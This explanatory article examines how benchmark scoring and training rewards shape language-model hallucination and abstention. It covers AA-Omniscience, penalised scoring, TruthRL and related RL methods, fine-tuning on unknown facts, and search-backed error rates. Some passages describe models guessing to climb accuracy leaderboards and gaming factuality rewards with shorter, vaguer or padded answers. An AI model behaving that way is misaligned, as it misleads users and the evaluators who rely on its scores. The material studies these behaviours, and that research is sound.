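For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Most people would probably accept that trade on questions about a stranger's life, but only the seven right answers affect plain accuracy. The check cannot raise accuracy because it never adds a right answer, and it lowers accuracy whenever the first answer was right and the second disagreed with it.

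Even a small penalty for wrong answers would make the check raise a model's score instead of lowering it. The score rises when the penalty multiplied by the number of wrong answers removed exceeds the number of right answers lost. That requires a penalty of about 0.2 points for GPT-5 and about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, where the check was least efficient.

The team then added the scoring rule to each question and repeated the test with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They described the rule to the models as credit for abstaining, and a smaller trial suggested that describing it as a penalty works about equally well. The table gives average scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1.

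| Model | No penalty: baseline → with the method | Penalty of 1: baseline → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method now scored best for every model, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But the improvement in the first column comes from a different procedure. When the rule said that abstaining earned nothing, the team had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Abstaining can't improve accuracy. The experiment shows that when the rule is stated, a developer can build a model that guesses under one rule, abstains under another, and scores well under both.

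Stating the rule had a large effect even without the method. With an error penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When told that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its usual caution had kept it from giving some correct answers.

The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not enough. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Stating a threshold is useful only if the model can accurately estimate whether its answer meets it, and these models were badly overconfident.

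An open rubric can also change a ranking. When o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were told in the question to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model had led only because it guessed more often.

GPT-5-mini gained the extra points, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gave nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one, so most of its abstentions were evidently sensible.

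### The AA-Omniscience index

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers in its main score. It has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct.

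With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so it rewards answering when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate again excludes correct answers.

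In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had measured on its test, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%. This means that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or 37% of all questions. On the remaining 6%, it abstained or was partly correct. The index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so GPT-5.5 scored 57 − 37 = 20.

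The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. For each real model, two figures are published. The others are calculated from those two and can be off by a few points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
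| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (latest, version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| An imaginary model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

When Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The real improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 abstains about as often as Fable 5.1 did, so most of its gain over 5.1 seems to come from knowing more. On questions it can't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more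 than half the time.

Ranking models by hallucination rate gives a very different order. On the September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, so it can't know much about coal coke or contract law. If it got 2 questions in 100 right, got 1 wrong and abstained on 97, its hallucination rate would be 1 in 98, or about 1%, and its index would be 1. A model can get a rate this low by abstaining on nearly everything, even if it is bad at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

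On the current leaderboard, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Large models can evidently be trained to decline to answer too. But a model chosen by this rate alone could be one that hardly ever answers. Conversely, DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both accuracy and the index but 15th on avoiding hallucination.

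The index has a similar but milder weakness. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have come fourth out of 36 in their first round. No model came close to abstaining that often, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

Developers publish a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, includes results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Compared with its predecessor Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share correct minus the share incorrect, was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. (This corresponds to an index of 57. Artificial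 Analysis' figure of 43 for Fable 5.1 comes from a different set of questions and from the version with stricter safeguards, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

The net score stayed about the same, so the extra right answers and the extra wrong ones must have roughly cancelled out. Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for each wrong answer. If the newer model gives five more right answers and five more wrong ones per 100 questions, it gains five points under plain accuracy, breaks even with a penalty of 1, and loses ten points with a penalty of 3. An accuracy leaderboard would rank the newer model higher, but someone asking about a private person would probably be better off with the older one.

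A rise in accuracy alone can't show whether a model has learned more or is guessing more. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41%. Anthropic's main measure there was the net score, which at least keeps a model from raising its score by pure guessing when most of the guesses are wrong.

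### Why search doesn't remove the incentive

Tests that count only right answers still reward guessing when models can look things up. Search raises the probability of a right answer, p, on most questions, but the proof holds for any p above zero, whether the model's confidence comes from memory or from a web page. Some searches also find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example.

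Guesses on the questions that models can't answer can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose two search-backed models each find the answers to 950 questions out of 1,000 and find nothing on the other 50. One abstains on those 50 and scores 95%. The other guesses, gets 10 right and 40 wrong, and scores 96%. As search improves and the leading models score close together near the top, a one-point lead may reflect only a willingness to guess.

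Guessing can also keep a model from searching. A model that can tell when it doesn't know something is well placed to look it up, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with search tools even if they know relatively little. They didn't test this, but their suggestion fits the earlier finding that when facts had changed since training, every answer models gave without searching was wrong.

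### Objections to changing the scores

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Errors about people also vary in harm. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true answer does good, a model should make an accusation only when it is at least 99% confident, but that threshold would be far too strict for a question about someone's favourite film. A false accusation also often harms someone other than the user, so a penalty based only on what users want would be too low.

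Open rubrics avoid the need to agree on one penalty, but they make tests less like ordinary use. Hardly anyone tells a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this and note that tests with hidden rules could measure whether a model works out for itself how serious an error would be, which open rubrics can't. This seems to me the most serious limitation for questions about people, since a user who asks whether Varnholt has been accused of plagiarism "again" won't add that a mistake could ruin her.

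Models can also abstain too often. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions and is right about 70 of them. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it should abstain on all 100, which prevents 30 false answers but withholds 70 true ones. Someone trying to remember the title of a novel would be better off with the model's guesses, because they will recognise the right answer when they see it. A test with high penalties could push developers towards models that are safe mainly because they are unhelpful, of which MiniCPM5-1B is an extreme example.

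Dividing replies into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. A chatbot could say "I would guess Delft, but I found no source for it", which is more informative than "I don't know" and less misleading than "Delft" alone. It could also leave out the doubtful detail and give the rest of the biography. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to give credit for such replies, but their proposed scoring doesn't yet do so.

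The last objection is that the people who run popular tests may not change them. A company that makes its model more cautious before its rivals do will fall in the accuracy rankings, and results under new scoring are hard to compare with years of old ones. Running each test at several penalties also multiplies the cost. Kalai and colleagues want to change existing tests because separate hallucination tests have had so little influence, but that requires many organisations to cooperate. Most of the team worked for OpenAI when they did the research, and companies like OpenAI don't have to wait for anyone else, since they choose which scores to include in their own announcements.

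Some evaluators now penalize errors. Anthropic reports net scores, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit on its version of a legal test, Harvey LAB, for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Epoch AI, however, tells models taking SimpleQA Verified that errors carry no penalty. This is an open rubric in Kalai and colleagues' sense because it states the penalty, but the penalty is zero, so a model can only lose by abstaining.

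## How models are trained to be accurate or to abstain

Developers can also use scoring rules as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a practice question and a checker scores them. The checker may be another language model, a program that compares text, or a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, this changes how the model responds to questions it has never seen.

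Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. It calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A separate penalty, called the KL penalty, keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Suppose we ask a model eight times where Ilse Varnholt studied. It names the right university once, names wrong ones five times and abstains twice. The table shows each response's advantage under two rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation.

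| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.75 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. The three-valued reward makes abstention more likely in this example only because the model is wrong more often than right. If it had given five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average reward would be 0.5 and abstaining would have an advantage of −0.5. The advantage changes sign when right and wrong answers are equally common, which matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of 1.

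### How training can encourage fabrication

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If an example names Varnholt's university and the model has never stored that fact, the example trains the model to give an answer that its memory doesn't support. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages hallucination.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To work out which facts it knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

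The team trained one copy of the model only on unknown facts. At the best stopping point, it still answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly. After 50 passes through the data, when it had memorised the new facts, it answered only 55.8% correctly. A copy trained on facts that the original model sometimes got right fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%. The team graded by exact match, which can mark a valid answer wrong if its wording isn't on the accepted list (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026), but this is unlikely to explain a fall of about 40 points.

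The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy fell only as it learned them. For every 10% of the training set that consisted of memorised unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points, while the same share of known facts raised it by about 0.7. Accuracy also fell, though less, on types of question that were absent from the training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason: newly learned answers can become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

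Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts largely avoids the problem. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22 per 100 test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36. It also prevented the loss of accuracy from longer training.

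Training a model on more accurate text doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate. *FLAME* (2024) used retrieval to produce biographies that were more accurate than the ones the model wrote unaided. Fine-tuning on these biographies made the model less factual, while fine-tuning on its own output worked better, probably because the more accurate biographies contained facts the model had never stored.

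Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. For example, they changed the numbers from 1 to 2015 in one problem to "some positive integers". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse with this mixture.

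Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with the standard training. But the only answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so we can't tell whether the model also started refusing ordinary factual questions. A question about Varnholt's university also differs from one about aliens because it has an answer, even though the model lacks it.

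### Early rewards for supported and factual answers

Some early attempts to reward factual answers relied on human raters. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based browser with which it could search the web, open pages and save quotations. Raters compared pairs of answers along with their quotations, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by people using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

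The reward measured whether raters found an answer convincing, and Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to cherry-pick its references. They also found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited an unreliable source.

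*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations from sources. A program checked that each quotation matched its source word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer. The developers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to choose among answers, to train the system further, and to make it abstain when even its best answer scored poorly.

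In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) replaced human raters with an automatic fact checker. They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of several hundred well-known people, and used FActScore to check the claims against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they labelled the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

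In biographies of people who weren't in its training data, the resulting version of Llama 2 made 2.76 false claims per biography, compared with 6.30 for Meta's ordinary chat version. It also made slightly fewer correct claims, 19.32 against 21.41. The share of claims that were false was 12.0% instead of 22.6%, a reduction of 47%, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 53%. Training the chat version itself in this way produced a smaller improvement, with false claims falling from 6.30 to 4.38 and correct ones from 21.41 to 20.02.

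Most private people have no Wikipedia page to check claims against, so Tian and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model's own consistency. They turned each claim into a question and asked the model that question 20 times. If 70% of the answers give one birth year and 30% another, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Compared with plain supervised fine-tuning, training with this reward cut Llama 2's false claims from 6.49 to 3.69 per biography and its correct claims from 13.47 to 12.68. Like semantic entropy, the method can miss a wrong guess that the model gives consistently.

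### Rewarding abstention on short questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the three-valued reward from the Varnholt example to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model as the checker. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two columns.

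| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

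The right-or-wrong reward produced the most accurate models, but they almost never abstained. Without documents, it increased the number of wrong answers. The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by about 33 per 100 questions and right answers by one. With documents, it also raised accuracy by nearly seven points.

Almost none of the methods could answer the hardest CRAG questions, even with documents. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these questions and got the rest wrong, while some other methods gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. TruthRL helped Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, less. With documents, the model's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

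*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a different reward for abstaining on each question. Before this training, the researchers estimate the probability p that the agent will answer a question correctly. Abstaining earns 1 − p, apart from a scaling factor and a later adjustment. It therefore earns 0.2 on a question the agent gets right 80% of the time, which makes answering the better choice, and 0.9 on a question it gets right 10% of the time.

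The estimates could become outdated as the agent improves. The TruthRL team tried a similar method, giving abstention a full reward on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This worked slightly worse than the plain three-valued reward, and they suspect the fixed labels were the reason.

### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A single verdict of right or wrong is less informative for a biography than for a short answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, with the reward

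F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that a web search supports. The first term measures accuracy, the second detail, and the third general quality and relevance, as judged by a language model. The +1 in the first term also discourages very short answers. One supported claim out of one scores only 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91.

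In their main version, the team set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Across six tests, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. In biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, the share rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. On average, more than half of the claims in these biographies still lacked support, although some of those may have been true.

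Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a stricter but simpler reward. An answer gets a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong year reduces the reward to 0. The checker, a larger Qwen model, compares the entire answer with passages from saved web pages in one step, which makes training faster than it would be if each claim were checked separately.

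After training, the share of unsupported claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims stayed almost the same, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly learned to leave out doubtful details. On short questions from PopQA, its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and it abstained 55.2% of the time.

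This reward is less reliable for questions about people with few records. The checker looks only for contradictions, so an invented university for Varnholt would earn the full reward if no saved page named the real one. The team also dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so the training includes few questions about people like her. A model can still carry over caution it learned from well-documented subjects.

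Another option is to gather the evidence before training starts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores long answers against a prepared checklist of facts. It also rewards readability and penalizes excessive length.

### Shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers

A model can raise its share of true claims by saying less or by making safe but useless claims. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker rated the answer as both detailed and accurate.

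To measure the problem, the team had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. When they rewarded accuracy alone, GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised the share of supported claims to 74.5%, but the preference rate fell to 36.9% because the model added less relevant facts to its answers. Rewarding accuracy and relevance together raised the preference rate to 54.4%.

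Chen, Asai and colleagues also compared models on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the quality of replies to general requests. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed under their all-or-nothing reward, from 54.7 to 53.9, but fell to 42.2 when they rewarded the share of supported claims instead. Even with the all-or-nothing reward, too weak a KL penalty led the model to produce very short answers that avoided errors but told the reader little.

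Tian and colleagues counted correct claims as well as false ones, which would show whether a model made fewer false claims merely by saying less. They also used GPT-4 to judge fluency, and it rated the version trained with Wikipedia checks more fluent than the plain fine-tuned model in only 33 of 100 cases.

### Excessive abstention

Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score on short questions by never answering, and only the KL penalty discourages this. Chen, Asai and colleagues checked for excessive abstention by measuring accuracy on the questions the model answered. On PopQA, this accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so the model was abstaining mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

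TruthRL tested how much to reward a model for abstaining. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers on the CRAG benchmark from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The paper concluded that zero was best, using a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The 0.5 reward would be better if a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which seems likely for accusations against private people.

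The TruthRL paper also tested whether the models became more cautious on unrelated tasks by giving them school mathematics problems. The model trained with TruthRL answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%. A model trained with R-Tuning, an older method that teaches models to imitate "I don't know" on questions they can't answer, abstained on 91.3% of the problems.

GRPO can also become unable to correct excessive abstention. If all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't train the model to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors. *To Answer or to Abstain* tries to prevent it by adjusting the reward for abstaining during training.

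### Weak checkers

A well-designed reward does little good if the checker misjudges answers. TruthRL tested a simple rule-based program in place of its language-model checker, and the trained model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong, got essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. The program probably rejected so many valid answers that the model learned to abstain.

A checker can also reward something other than accuracy. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of unsupported claims in biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

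Researchers can look for such problems by testing the finished model with a different checker. TruthRL's error rate on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2% under three separate judges, so its improvement doesn't depend on one judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used different checkers for training and testing, but they didn't have people verify the long answers because of the cost. All the checkers are language models and may make the same mistakes, so these tests are weaker evidence than a human check would be.

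### Why rewards do not supply missing facts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If a model gives the right answer, Wageningen, in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including it. Even when training strengthens that answer, the model learns where Varnholt studied but not where any other hydrologist did.

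Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a missing fact, but this doesn't help it with other missing facts. None of the models Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned correctly answered more than 3.2% of the test questions about facts the model lacked before training.

Rewards can bring out facts that a model has stored but rarely uses. Llama 2 made 19.32 correct claims per biography after Tian and colleagues' Wikipedia-based training, compared with 13.47 after plain fine-tuning. The people in the test weren't in the training set, so the additional facts must have come from what the model had already stored. But these people were well known, and the model had plenty stored about them.

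When Chen, Asai and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to guess on every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. The training had taught it when to withhold an answer but had added almost no knowledge. If a closed-book model has never stored Varnholt's university, it can at best learn to say that it doesn't know. A search-backed model can learn to take the answer from a page such as her speaker biography.

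## How error rates differ with and without search

The fairest way to measure the effect of search is to give one model the same questions with search on and with search off, and have the same grader mark both sets of answers. Few published figures come from such a test. Many come from comparisons between two different products, or between one test run with search and a different test run without it.

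### FActScore and the first search-backed biographies

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested three systems with the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, for 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from what they had learned in training, while Perplexity combined a language model with a web search engine.

A language model drafted a list of the atomic claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, unsupported or irrelevant to the request. Whole sentences were too coarse to label because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its biographies, excluding refusals. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares.

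| System | Search | Declined | Claims per biography | Supported (FActScore) | Unsupported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | No | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

Perplexity's score understates how much more accurate it was. More than half of the points it lost were for irrelevant claims, often copied from search results that had little to do with the person. Only 12% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Perplexity's language model may have been better or worse than those in the other two products.

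Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Ten contained a wrong word, number or date that a single Wikipedia sentence would have corrected. For example, Perplexity named the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. Seven should have appeared on the person's Wikipedia page if true, such as a role for Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Some of the rest weren't factual errors, including five opinions copied from Wikipedia and three claims that annotators had mislabeled. Sentences with citations were no more likely to be supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

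ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity's score also fell, by half. Perplexity's drop seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that retrieval removed the disadvantage of rare facts on short questions. The results probably differ because a biography needs many facts. Once the model has used everything on an obscure person's short page, it has to stop, pad the answer with irrelevant search results, or invent something.

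FActScore also does not measure what an answer leaves out. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes this as measuring precision but not recall. In the 2023 study, one biography of Mary I of England was almost entirely accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims along with the score.

### The same models with browsing on and off

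OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a properly paired test. The prompts came from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that a language model wrote to elicit detailed answers. One part of LongFact covers specific things, such as a person or place, and the other covers broad concepts.

OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers. It listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten by searching the web, marking each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, first without browsing and then with it.

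| Model | FActScore (biographies) | LongFact (people, places and other things) | LongFact (concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% → 1.0% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 1.1% → 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% → 2.1% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 0.9% → 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% → 5.7% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% → 5.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 2.3% → 3.1% |

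These figures come from two OpenAI bar charts, one for browsing off and one for browsing on, and it is easy to match a bar to the wrong model. According to the accompanying text, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on all three tests in both settings, which is consistent with o3's 24.2% being 6.5 times gpt-5-thinking's 3.7%. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives the same values for GPT-5 and o3 with browsing on. Going by the order of the legend, the 37.7% belongs to o4-mini, which fits OpenAI's statement that all three GPT-5 models made fewer errors than o3 and o4-mini.

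Browsing removed 73–86% of errors in biographies, 35–57% of errors about particular things, and at most 36% of errors about concepts. The theory of rare facts predicts roughly this pattern, because biographies depend on rare facts more than explanations of concepts do.

The choice of model mattered more than search. On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing. Search also can't help much when a model already makes few errors. In biographies, it reduced false claims by 33 per 100 for o4-mini but by only about three per 100 for gpt-5-thinking.

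Small error rates add up over a long answer. If errors were independent, a biography with 40 claims would contain at least one false claim 78% of the time at an error rate of 3.7%, and 33% of the time at 1.0%. The true figures are probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Even with search, though, a detailed biography from gpt-5-thinking is far from certain to be error-free.

GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, appear only in the chart for browsing off, with error rates on biographies of 5.6% and 6.9%. Both did much better than o3, although GPT-4o is older and slightly less accurate than o3 on SimpleQA. o3 may have volunteered more obscure details, but the charts don't give the number of claims or refusals. Min and colleagues wanted both figures published to settle questions like this.

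The error rates for search-backed biographies, 28.5% for Perplexity in 2023 and 1.0% for GPT-5, are not directly comparable. The older study counted irrelevant claims as failures and accepted only Wikipedia as evidence, while OpenAI's grader counted false claims and could use the whole web.

Both tests ask about notable people, who are easy to find with a search engine. Without search, a model makes more errors about a lesser-known person like Ilse Varnholt, so search could correct more of them, but it is also more likely to fail. The paired figures don't show which effect is larger.

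### The invalid comparison of 9.6% and 47%

OpenAI's figures of 9.6% and 47% for gpt-5-main measure different things, though they are often cited as GPT-5's hallucination rates with and without web access.

| | The 9.6% figure | The 47% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | On | Off |
| Questions | Prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations | SimpleQA |
| What it counts | Claims with a minor or major error | Questions answered wrongly |

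SimpleQA is deliberately much harder than everyday use, and each answer consists of a single difficult claim. In contrast, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main made an average of 5.9 correct claims per response to the everyday prompts, and many of those claims would have been easy.

The comparison is misleading because error rates also depend heavily on the test. With browsing off, gpt-5-main had an error rate of 47% on SimpleQA, 6.9% on FActScore and 0.8% on LongFact's questions about concepts, a difference of nearly 60 times between the highest and lowest. Comparing the 9.6% with browsing to the 6.9% without it would suggest that search makes GPT-5 less accurate, but that conclusion would be equally unjustified.

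Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the memory test in Google's FACTS benchmark and 83.8% on its search test, according to Hacks/Hackers. The two tests contain different questions, so the gap of seven points doesn't measure the benefit of search.

### Newer results

The newest figures from a major AI company comparing error rates with and without search appear to be those for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and shows the rates in charts; the numbers here come from press reports. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, repeats Mashable's figures for three models, and Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.8% with web access.

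According to AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, 5.8% is the share of responses with at least one major error. Only 0.8% of individual claims were wrong. The table's figures without search probably also count responses with a major error, but this is an assumption.

| Model | Without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
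| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% |

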